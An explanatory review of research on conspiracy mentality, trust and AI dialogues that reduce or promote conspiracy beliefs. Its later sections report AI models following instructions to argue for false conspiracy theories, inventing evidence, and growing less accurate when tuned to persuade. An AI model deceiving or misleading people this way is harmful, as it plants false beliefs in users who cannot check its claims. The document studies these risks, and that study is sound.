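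Someone who trusts experts no more than amateurs will keep any opinion she already had, so she can disbelieve selectively without favouring amateurs. Deferring to authority also has a drawback. People low in conspiracy mentality agreed more with any account that came from a powerful source, which would help an official who was lying. Imhoff nevertheless thought that people need some bias toward authority, because nobody can check everything and a university post or a good newspaper's name is often a valid clue.

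The researchers measured participants' existing conspiracy mentality and did not try to change it, so the results don't show what causes what, Imhoff said. The experiments also covered only one kind of history.

Outside experiments, people choose their own sources, and their choices are less even-handed. *Paranoid beliefs and conspiracy mentality are associated with different forms of mistrust*, a study in three countries, found that conspiracy mentality had a correlation of −0.12 with trust in the media and +0.13 with trust in informal sources (correlations run from −1 to +1, and 0 means no link). Both are weak compared with its correlation of −0.34 with political trust, so suspicion of politicians seems more central to conspiracy mentality than suspicion of journalists. *The role of conspiracy mindset in reducing support for child vaccination* describes Americans with a conspiracy mindset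 who avoided news sources likely to support the government's explanations. It interprets this as a search for confirmation, not simply for an explanation.

### Is it a general lack of trust?

Conspiracy mentality might be only one sign of a low opinion of people in general. PsyPost's *People with a higher conspiracy mentality* (2022) describes an experiment in which people looked at faces designed to seem trustworthy, neutral or untrustworthy. Those with a stronger conspiracy mentality were less likely to call faces of any of the three kinds trustworthy. The result was the same with photographs of real people. In signal detection terms, this is a difference in response bias.

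The three-country study used a perceptual test of trust and scored it the same way. Conspiracy mentality had no link with discernment (0.01) and only a slight link with the tendency to distrust (−0.09), which nearly disappeared in a fuller analysis. Paranoia, the belief that other people mean to harm you personally, was more closely linked to the tendency to distrust (−0.25). Conspiracy-minded people may therefore seem generally suspicious partly because some of them are also paranoid.

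In *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy*, Tanzer, Campbell and colleagues (2024) examined distrust and judgements of news together. They gave 705 people in Britain, and later another 502, a questionnaire that separately scores trust, mistrust and credulity of what others tell them. Mistrustful people agree, for example, that putting too much faith in others' words will get them hurt, while credulous people say that others easily talk them out of their opinions.

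Participants then rated the accuracy of 20 politically neutral headlines, some real and some false. The table shows how each trait correlated with their ratings. Correlations between about -0.1 and 0.1 are too weak to be sure of.

| Trait | Belief in false headlines | Belief in real headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first study | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Trust, second study | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
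| Mistrust, first study | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Mistrust, second study | 0.14 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Credulity, first study | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Credulity, second study | 0.17 | 0.03 | −0.14 |
| Conspiracy mentality, first study | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.15 |

Mistrustful people believed as many real headlines as other people did, and in the second study they believed slightly more false ones. Blanket skepticism would have led them to believe fewer of both. Conspiracy-minded people in the first study were likewise no more doubtful of news in general, and if anything leaned toward believing it.

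These links are small. The largest, 0.19, accounts for less than 4% of the differences between people in how much false news they believed. In the first study, after Tanzer and colleagues allowed for reflective thinking, education and other factors, conspiracy-minded people still believed more false headlines but were no longer clearly worse at telling real from false. The questionnaire is about trust in people generally, so someone who is wary of neighbours and strangers may still trust the BBC.

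Mistrust and credulity were both associated with a stronger conspiracy mentality and more doubts about vaccines. Credulous people may resist official advice because other advice persuaded them first. Telling them to be less trusting could make things worse if they mainly become less trusting of doctors and journalists.

All these results are correlations. Tanzer and colleagues suspected that a difficult childhood might teach people to mistrust what they hear or leave them unable to judge it. People who reported more childhood adversity scored higher on mistrust and credulity, but they were not directly worse at telling real headlines from false ones. The study found only a small indirect link through those two traits, and it measured adversity by asking adults to recall their childhoods.

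### Independent thinkers who take advice

Conspiracy believers often say that they do their own research instead of relying on others. Altay and colleagues (2023) tested this in two experiments with 864 people in Britain and Pakistan, reported in *Conspiracy believers claim to be free thinkers but (Under)Use advice like everyone else*. Typically, participants in such a task make an estimate, see somebody else's and can then revise their own. A person who goes from 100 to 130 after seeing an estimate of 200 has moved 30% of the way toward the advice.

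Conspiracy mentality made no difference to how much people used information from others, whether the task involved text or images. Like most people, believers gave advice too little weight. But they were more likely to say that they relied little on others than to behave that way. Altay and colleagues concluded that believers' suspicion of experts probably doesn't come from a general habit of ignoring other people. This fits Imhoff's experiments, in which authority lost its usual advantage.

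A newer experiment, *Do Your Own Research (?)* (2026), tested whether people who believe conspiracy theories prefer to see evidence for themselves rather than take someone else's word. In a perceptual task, conspiracy belief was weakly linked to that preference. Sancar and colleagues (2025) use the term "misplaced distrust" for people who seem to trust themselves more than others when gathering information but use advice about as much as anyone.

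### Believing that someone is both dead and alive

Psychologists have often described conspiracy believers as willing to accept almost anything except the official story. The best-known evidence comes from Wood and colleagues, who asked 137 British students about the death of Princess Diana. Students who believed more strongly that Diana had faked her own death also tended to believe more strongly that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her (a correlation of 0.25). In a second study, of 102 students, those who believed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was still alive also tended to believe more strongly that he had died before American forces raided his house (a correlation of 0.21).

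Belief in a cover-up accounted for the second result. Students who thought the American government was hiding something about the raid were more willing to accept either theory. Once the researchers controlled for this suspicion, belief in one theory no longer predicted belief in the other. Wood and colleagues concluded that distrust of authorities can matter more to believers than the details of any one theory.

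But a correlation between belief in two theories doesn't mean that anyone believes both. Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, pointed out that people who reject both can produce the correlation. The table shows how 100 imaginary people rate two theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| People | "Diana was murdered" | "Diana faked her death" |
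|---|---|---|
| 50 who are sure it was an accident | 1 | 1 |
| 30 who are fairly sure it was an accident | 2 | 2 |
| 10 who think it was murder | 5 | 2 |
| 10 who think she is alive | 2 | 5 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.34, even though nobody in the table agrees with both theories. It is positive because the 50 people who are sure it was an accident give both theories the lowest rating. Among the 20 who reject the accident explanation, the correlation is −1, as expected when people choose one theory over the other.

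Van Prooijen and colleagues asked 7,641 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States whether they believed rival theories of events such as Diana's death and the September 11 attacks, and whether they believed the official account. Belief in one theory correlated with belief in a rival theory at 0.40 overall, and at 0.43 among people who believed the official account. Among those who rejected the official account, the correlation was −0.13, and it fell to −0.25 when one theory was that the person had died and the other that the person was still alive.

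The average ratings also show that people who reject an official story don't accept every alternative. In the British study, those who didn't believe Diana died in an accident gave an average of 3.68 out of 5 to the theory that the government killed her, but only 1.31 to the theory that she faked her death.

Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, accept this criticism of the correlations but still think that believers are inconsistent. They argue that if two theories can't both be true, the probabilities a person gives them should add up to no more than 100%. You can reasonably think your keys are equally likely to be in the door or in the kitchen, but you can't reasonably be 90% sure of each.

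Miani and colleagues reanalysed eight earlier studies, including those by van Prooijen and colleagues, with 8,590 participants in total. They converted each rating into a probability, with "strongly disagree" as 0% and "strongly agree" as 100%, and counted a person as incoherent if the total for two rival theories was more than 100%. Of the people high in conspiracy belief, 58% were incoherent about at least one pair of theories, compared with 11% of those low in it.

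This conversion makes inconsistency look more common than it may be. On a five-point scale, a 2 becomes 25% and a 5 becomes 100%. The 20 people in the table who reject the accident would each total 125% and count as incoherent, although each disagrees with one of the theories. So would someone who answered "unsure" to one theory and "agree" to the other. People who reject the official story generally rate its rivals higher, so they are more likely to exceed 100% even if they never endorse both. Van Prooijen and colleagues used a stricter count and found that, on average, fewer than 3% of participants believed two incompatible theories.

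In a new experiment, Miani and colleagues avoided the conversion by asking 469 Americans for probabilities directly. Participants read invented stories, so they couldn't have heard the theories before. In one, a politician's eight-year-old daughter disappears while skiing and returns three days later. Some participants judged two conspiracy explanations, that her father had hidden her to misuse public money and that she had escaped from secret forced labour. Others judged two accidents, a fall from a cliff and an avalanche.

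People with a stronger conspiracy mentality were more likely to give the conspiracy explanations totals above 100%, and their totals exceeded 100% by more. This pattern did not appear for the accidents. The explanations aren't perfectly incompatible, since the girl could have both fallen from a cliff and been caught in an avalanche. But that objection applies to both kinds of pair, so it doesn't explain why conspiracy mentality was linked to excessive totals only for the conspiracy explanations.

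Other participants estimated the probability that a statement was true, for example that the girl had fallen, and the probability that it was false. The two should add up to 100%. People with a stronger conspiracy mentality were more likely to give estimates that didn't, whether or not the statement involved a plot. Miani and colleagues therefore see two causes: less care about consistency in general, and an extra willingness to believe any explanation that fits a suspicious view of the world.

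How often people believe incompatible theories depends heavily on the theories. In one survey, 34% of respondents thought it at least probably true both that China had released the COVID-19 virus by accident and that China had released it as a weapon, according to *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?*. Only 15% said the same of the theories that China had released it as a weapon and that the United States had released it by accident. Many of the 34% may simply have meant that China was to blame.

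Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019), in *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, also interviewed Serbian participants who had given contradictory answers, and found that some dealt with the contradiction by keeping what they saw as the essential point of both theories and playing down the rest. Across the whole sample of 252, beliefs in two theories were positively correlated if both could conceivably be true, and negatively correlated or uncorrelated if they couldn't.

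Distrust may be both a cause and a result of believing conspiracy theories. *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* reports that 10.6% of online comments supporting conspiracy theories expressed mistrust, compared with 1.4% of those opposing them, but comments can't show which came first. Miani and colleagues cite studies that followed people over time and found that a conspiracy mentality led people to believe particular theories, and that believing particular theories strengthened the mentality. Someone could therefore start by believing one story about a cover-up and only later come to distrust the news in general.

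Pointing out contradictions doesn't seem to change many minds. Miani and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained people to notice inconsistencies, asked them to reconcile incompatible claims, or confronted them with their own conflicting answers. None of these methods made participants less willing to endorse incompatible claims, largely because participants found ways to explain the conflict away.

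## Conversations with AI that reduce false beliefs

Few people have changed their minds when shown that their theories contradict each other. Evidence against the reasons they give for a theory has worked better, and AI models can now supply such evidence to thousands of people who each have different reasons. In a debunking dialogue, a person states a false belief and an AI model argues against it with evidence.

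Earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had mostly small effects. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which fact-checking and alternative explanations reduced such beliefs modestly. One possible reason is that researchers had to rely mostly on static materials, as Dollman (2025) points out in *Debunkbot Analysis*. A leaflet about the moon landings, for example, can't be adapted to a reader whose doubts rest on something it leaves out.

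### One conversation, step by step

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported the best-known test of these dialogues in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people who rated it 50 or more.

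Next, the researchers gave the model the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and told it to persuade the participant that the theory was wrong. For example, someone who thought the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave might learn that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, the participant rated the same sentence again.

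A control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. This comparison is needed because people who give a very high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who had discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. About 27% of those who had the discussion ended up below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, their belief had not risen again.

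The conversation also reduced belief in 15 other popular conspiracy theories that it hadn't covered, by about 3 points on average. Two months later, belief in them was still about 2.5 points below where it had started.

These figures come from the original paper, whose data later turned out to contain errors. The journal *Science* published a warning while it checked them. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the average reduction at about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments,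 according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

A harder problem is that nearly all the theories were false, so people who had simply become more doubtful of every theory would also have lowered their ratings. Costello and colleagues checked for this among the 1.2% of participants, about two dozen people, who had named a true conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on mind control. The dialogue didn't clearly reduce their belief, and its effect on them differed significantly from its effect on everyone else. But with so few people, the estimate was compatible with anything from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that dialogues reduce false beliefs than that they improve discernment.

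### Removing one ingredient at a time

A conversation like this might work because the AI has good evidence, because people assume a machine is neutral, because they respond to its patience, or because its long answers wear them down. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments to find out which of these the effect depends on.

The first experiment had 1,290 participants and eight versions of the dialogue. One version closely followed the original, and each of the others changed one feature of the conversation or of how the researchers measured belief.

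| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Like the original | 10.9 |
| AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
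| AI may not use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the original. In it, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but had to persuade them some other way. It usually acknowledged their feelings and asked them to think of the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of the September 11 attacks. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

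Consistent with this, belief fell further in conversations where the AI's first message contained more evidence or cited more sources, but not in those where it did more to build rapport, tell stories or appeal to empathy. When people whose belief had fallen explained what had persuaded them, most mentioned facts and logic that addressed what they had said.

The version without facts does not perfectly isolate the effect of facts, because the AI used more stories and emotional appeals instead, which may have irritated some participants. Costello and colleagues also acknowledge that removing facts removed sources and precision. The other results are less exact than the table suggests, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the original effect. Neutrality and politeness could each contribute a few points undetected.

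The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation is necessary. The full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message responding to the participant's own reasons lowered it by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated subject lowered it by 1.4. Most of the benefit comes from one relevant answer, though the exchange that follows may add something.

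### Whether people have to trust the AI

A person who distrusts journalists might also distrust a chatbot, and so give little weight to even excellent evidence from it. To check this, Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 participants. Before the conversation, all had rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale.

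The dialogue lowered belief by about 2.1 points more for each extra point of trust in AI. It still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average. In the 2024 experiments, the effects were also larger among people with more trust in institutions.

A Bayesian would behave much like this. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. Suppose, in Bovens and Hartmann's model of trust, that an uninformative source is no better than a coin toss. Someone 80.5% sure of a claim would then make the same change after a single denial from a source they gave a 36% chance of being informative. This comparison is crude because it treats an average as one person, but it gives an idea of the size of the change. The AI offered many pieces of evidence, so people gave them much less weight than a fully trusting reader would have.

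Trust in AI might matter because people think a machine has no political side. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this by telling some of its 955 participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert. The study also varied whether the AI wrote in a humanlike tone, and whether participants discussed a conspiracy theory or a different kind of unfounded belief. Belief fell by similar amounts in the AI and expert groups, according to the summary in *Just the Facts*. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* attributes the persuasion to the quality of the arguments, not the identity of the messenger.

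That conclusion goes a little too far. An expert is also a credible source, so the experiment replaced one messenger that many people trust with another. The result shows that a human expert with the same evidence might do as well. Researchers would have to attribute the same arguments to someone whom people who distrust the media also distrust, such as a newspaper reporter or a government spokesman, to learn whether the messenger matters to them.

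### Theories about events still unfolding

An AI model can draw on decades of research when it discusses the moon landings, but on far less a few days after a shooting, when the motive is unknown and rumours are spreading. Within a week of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it.

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested AI dialogues in the days after that attempt and again after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025. The experiments had 472 and 1,042 participants who held conspiracy beliefs about the events. About half discussed their theory with a Google Gemini model. A second group debated cats and dogs with the model, and a third read 15 facts about the event, with citations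 to news organisations including Fox News and CNN.

The table shows how much more the debunking dialogue changed people's answers, on scales from 0 to 100, than each alternative did. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Answer | Trump, compared with unrelated chat | Trump, compared with list | Kirk, compared with unrelated chat | Kirk, compared with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
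| Belief in own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2* | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| Belief in hidden factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4* | −0.1* | +5.1 | +2.2* |

The effect on people's own theories was about half as large as in the 2024 experiments, as one would expect if the AI persuades people mainly with evidence and had less of it to use. After the Trump shooting, the AI relied less on facts and more on urging caution. It told people that unanswered questions are not evidence of a plot, and asked what would change their minds. After Kirk's death, when more was known, it argued much as it did about older theories.

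The list of facts lowered belief in people's own theories by only about 1 point (calculated by subtraction). It did better on the general question of a cover-up in the Trump experiment, with roughly half the effect of the dialogue. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, a single message that answered the participant's own reasons worked nearly as well as a whole conversation. The two studies covered different theories, but together they suggest that evidence has to address what a particular person finds convincing. News reports can rarely do that because they are written for all their readers at once.

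Republicans believed more strongly in conspiracies about both events, but Costello and colleagues found no reliable difference between the parties in how much the dialogue changed people's minds. There was some sign of a difference in the Trump experiment, but it could have been chance. If party loyalty had controlled how people treated the evidence, one party should have resisted more.

The researchers also tested whether the dialogues affected beliefs about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police arrested a gunman found hiding on Trump's property. People who had had the debunking dialogue were less likely to think that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. But in the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the dialogue had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack soon afterwards on a Mormon church in Michigan. Belief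 in other popular theories fell slightly, but the reduction was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

Arguing against conspiracies this early carries its own risk. The researchers had told the model to argue against a plot regardless of what investigators might later discover, so it made people's beliefs more accurate only if there was no plot. The model also got a basic fact wrong in 34 of the conversations after Kirk's death, telling people that nobody had murdered him, presumably because the killing was too recent for its training data.

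### Beliefs tied to prejudice and party

People have used antisemitic conspiracy theories for centuries to justify hostility toward Jews, so these beliefs should be especially hard to change if people hold them for reasons other than evidence. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans in January 2025. All of them endorsed at least one such theory, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some discussed a theory they endorsed with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

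The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points, or 16%, compared with a conversation about working from home. The effect was similar to those for other conspiracy theories, but smaller among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories in general. The dialogue didn't change the average participant's opinion of Jews, but it raised the ratings given by the 266 people who started with an unfavourable opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

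Participants who believed that someone was deliberately replacing white Christians supported the theory with many different claims, and 60% of these claims came from only one person each. It would therefore be hard to address them in a standard leaflet.

Average belief among people who took part in the dialogue fell from 82.3 before it to 67.4 just after it, and was 70.3 a month later. But belief had also drifted down among people who never heard the counterarguments, so Rabb and colleagues estimated that about half of the effect was still detectable, a weaker result than the one from 2024.

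Dialogues have had much smaller effects on the belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested them before the 2024 election on Republicans who believed in election fraud. The two experiments had 1,802 participants, according to the paper's abstract. A dialogue that used evidence made people less sure of their own claims about fraud by roughly 2 to 4 points, depending on which participants the researchers included.

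It was also less clear how much the evidence mattered. In the second experiment, an AI that told people to stop believing in the fraud but gave no evidence did not weaken their confidence in their own claims. But in the sample the researchers had specified in advance, it did about as well as the evidence-based dialogue at reducing belief that fraud had changed the result. With a different choice of participants, the evidence-based dialogue did better.

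In the 2024 experiments, by comparison, dialogues lowered belief in election fraud by 10.6 points, but the figure is imprecise because few participants chose that subject. Hopkins and colleagues also studied only Republicans, for whom Trump's claim about the election had become a party position. Even so, *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that learning the facts gave Republicans lasting confidence that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud. The amount or choice of evidence may therefore matter more than the subject. In a thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, dialogues rarely changed people's beliefs, but the AI made unsupported claims and did not always follow its instructions, which made it hard to treat all participants the same way and win their trust.

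### What the results imply about motives

In *Just the Facts*, evidence reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even among people who were almost certain of their theory. Belief fell by 7.3 points among people who said that most or all of their friends and family shared it. Many psychologists have explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as a sense of control, a feeling of being special or membership of a group. If people believed a theory only because it met such a need, evidence should have made little difference, and sympathy might have worked better.

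This is strong evidence against a purely motivational account, but it is compatible with a weaker one. Kunda had argued that people reach the conclusions they want only as far as they can find respectable reasons for them, so a dialogue that refutes those reasons could change the mind of someone who badly wants the theory to be true. None of these experiments separated wishes from prior beliefs as Thaler's did, so they can't show how much motives contributed to people's beliefs before the conversation.

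Some of the results do suggest motivated reasoning. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was only 5.8 points among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world. The most antisemitic participants were also harder to persuade. But people who care about a theory have probably read more about it and may have seen more apparent evidence for it. A Bayesian who had seen more evidence for one side would also change their mind less.

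Expecting a debate didn't make people more resistant either. Little and Nunnari had found that having to argue for a position biased how people handled evidence, but the debate in *Just the Facts* was private, and nobody had to defend a side in front of allies.

People can respond to bad arguments as well as good ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, that models told to argue for false conspiracy theories can also persuade people.

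### Volunteers, dropouts and people who say what researchers want

Nearly all these participants were Americans who take online surveys for money. In *Just the Facts*, they were better educated and less religious than the general population. They didn't know when they signed up that the study concerned conspiracy theories, so the sample wasn't limited to people eager to discuss them. But people who spend every evening in a group devoted to a theory are unlikely to be well represented. They may also refuse to talk to a debunking chatbot, or regard it as part of the conspiracy.

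People who dislike having their beliefs challenged may also leave partway through, so that only the persuadable remain. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during the debunking dialogue, 3 during the unrelated chat and none while reading the list of facts. Costello and colleagues assumed that everyone who left had not changed their mind at all, and the effects remained. Under harsher assumptions, they could no longer be sure that the dialogue had worked better than the list in the Trump experiment, but all the main results of the Kirk experiment held. In the first election experiment, 15% of people in the evidence-based chat left, compared with 7% in the chat without evidence.

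Participants might also lower their ratings out of politeness, or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find. Rabb and colleagues tested this by simply telling one group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. This hinted at the desired answer just as clearly, but the full dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more. This is good evidence, although being told off may provoke defiance where a civil argument would not. The two-month follow-up also counts against politeness, since few people would remember to keep up the pretence. So does the fact that the effect was no larger when participants had the extra hint of knowing that the AI was meant to persuade them.

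The more serious limitation is that much of the belief remains. Of 1,058 people in *Just the Facts* who explained their reaction to a dialogue that used evidence, 45% had not lowered their rating. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began with a rating above 50 ended below it. The average participant still thought afterward that the theory was about 66% likely to be true.

Because these ratings are probabilities, they can also be used to assess people's calibration. Only about 1% of the theories that people named in the 2024 experiments were clearly true, yet believers in such theories typically start by giving them a probability of around 80%. A fall to 66% is a large effect by the standards of psychology, but it still leaves people badly overconfident.

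### Less belief in the plot, but not much more trust

A person can give up a theory about a shooting and still think the authorities are lying about it. After the attempt on Trump's life, conversations with AI made people doubt their theories without clearly raising their trust in the official explanation. At the time, officials had explained little beyond admitting that security had failed.

In the Kirk experiment, where officials had given an account of the killer and his motives, the dialogue raised trust in that account by 5.1 points compared with the unrelated chat. Reading the list of facts alone produced more than half of this gain, and the difference between the dialogue and the list could have been chance. The list had barely affected people's belief in their own theories, however. Trust in the official account and belief in a particular plot therefore seem to respond to different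 things, and neither is the same as trusting journalists or the government in general. A debunking dialogue may weaken someone's belief in one theory without making them any less distrustful of the next news report.

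## How AI can mislead, and whether people trust it well

People who talked with a debunking AI changed their minds mainly because of the evidence it gave them, but they had little chance to check that evidence during the conversation. A model arguing for a false theory can also produce what looks like evidence. Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to measure how much such a model can change people's beliefs.

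Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on the 0-to-100 scale from the debunking experiments, so belief had about as much room to rise as to fall. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects, and when the researchers told it to argue for the theory, it did so in 97% of conversations. The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third, in which they told the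 standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the AI's supporting claims that a fact-checking model scored as false.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
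| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The fourth experiment used standard versions of the last three models and of GPT-5.2, which behaved very differently from the others. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for a theory, it usually argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a model that resists such instructions, but three of the four companies had not done so at the time.

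The accuracy instruction cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In 15% of the conversations, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it after starting to lay out accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief 64% as much as before, because true statements can mislead. For example, a model could truthfully describe the CIA's past experiments on mind control and leave the listener to conclude that the agency is running new ones. The comparison between experiments is a little rough, since the researchers recruited each group separately and the third group was about ten years younger on average.

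Debunking more often shifted people by a large amount, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Debunking also had a larger effect on what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, people wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by about 24 percentage points. The three models that argued for the theories raised that share by only 4 to 9 points, and each of those increases could have been chance.

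Participants who had heard the AI's arguments for a theory then read a notice that it might have used false information, and talked to a second model that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. These results are encouraging, but the second model had the whole transcript and the correction came immediately, while someone misled by a chatbot at home may never learn of it.

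In the first experiment, people's trust in AI did not follow its accuracy. It rose slightly after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the AI had misled them by arguing for the theory and by 0.37 when it had argued against it. Participants also thought the arguments for the theory were stronger and contained more that was new to them. They may have enjoyed hearing that their suspicions were right. They considered the AI about equally unbiased in both cases.

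### More persuasive and less accurate

An AI can mislead people without being told to lie. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that models became less accurate when the researchers made them more persuasive. The study covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, such as housing and immigration. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion, talked with a model that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again.

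AI models persuaded people more by giving facts and evidence than by telling stories or appealing to their moral values. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, while those told to focus on information moved them by 10.6. But telling models to focus on information also made their claims less accurate. In a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

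Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average conversation in their study, the AI made 5.6 such claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would therefore rise from about one to six or seven.

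The models seem to make false claims because they pack in so much information, and those claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Likewise, in the conspiracy experiments, Gemini's supporting claims were false about twice as often as Claude's, yet Gemini raised belief less. An AI company could therefore make a model more accurate without necessarily making it less convincing. But training a model only to convince people may unintentionally make it less accurate.

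The study measured opinions on policy, and changing someone's opinion isn't the same as giving them a false belief. It also tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact error rates are out of date. The more lasting problem is that listeners were persuaded by the amount of information they were given and couldn't easily tell how much of it was true.

### What an "AI-generated" label does to text

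A label on AI-written text might make readers more careful, but like a label on an image, it indicates how the text was produced, not whether it is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested such labels with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*.

In the first of two experiments, participants saw 16 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT had written half and people had written the rest. An AI label made participants slightly more skeptical of a headline, whether it was true or false and whether ChatGPT or a person had written it. The label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.7 percentage points, while a label reading "False" had more than three times the effect. ChatGPT's writing did not cause the skepticism, because participants who saw no labels rated its versions as slightly more accurate than the originals.

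The second experiment suggested that readers assumed more automation than the label implied. The label caused clear doubt when the researchers said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and also when they gave no explanation. It didn't when they explained that AI had only improved the wording or produced a first draft. Readers who assume that nobody has checked an article have a reason to doubt it, but they can't tell from the label alone whether that assumption is right.

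Labeling text as AI-generated seems to matter less when the text contains an argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. It made no clear difference whether the message was labeled as written by an expert AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. The label also didn't change how accurate participants thought the message was, although nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

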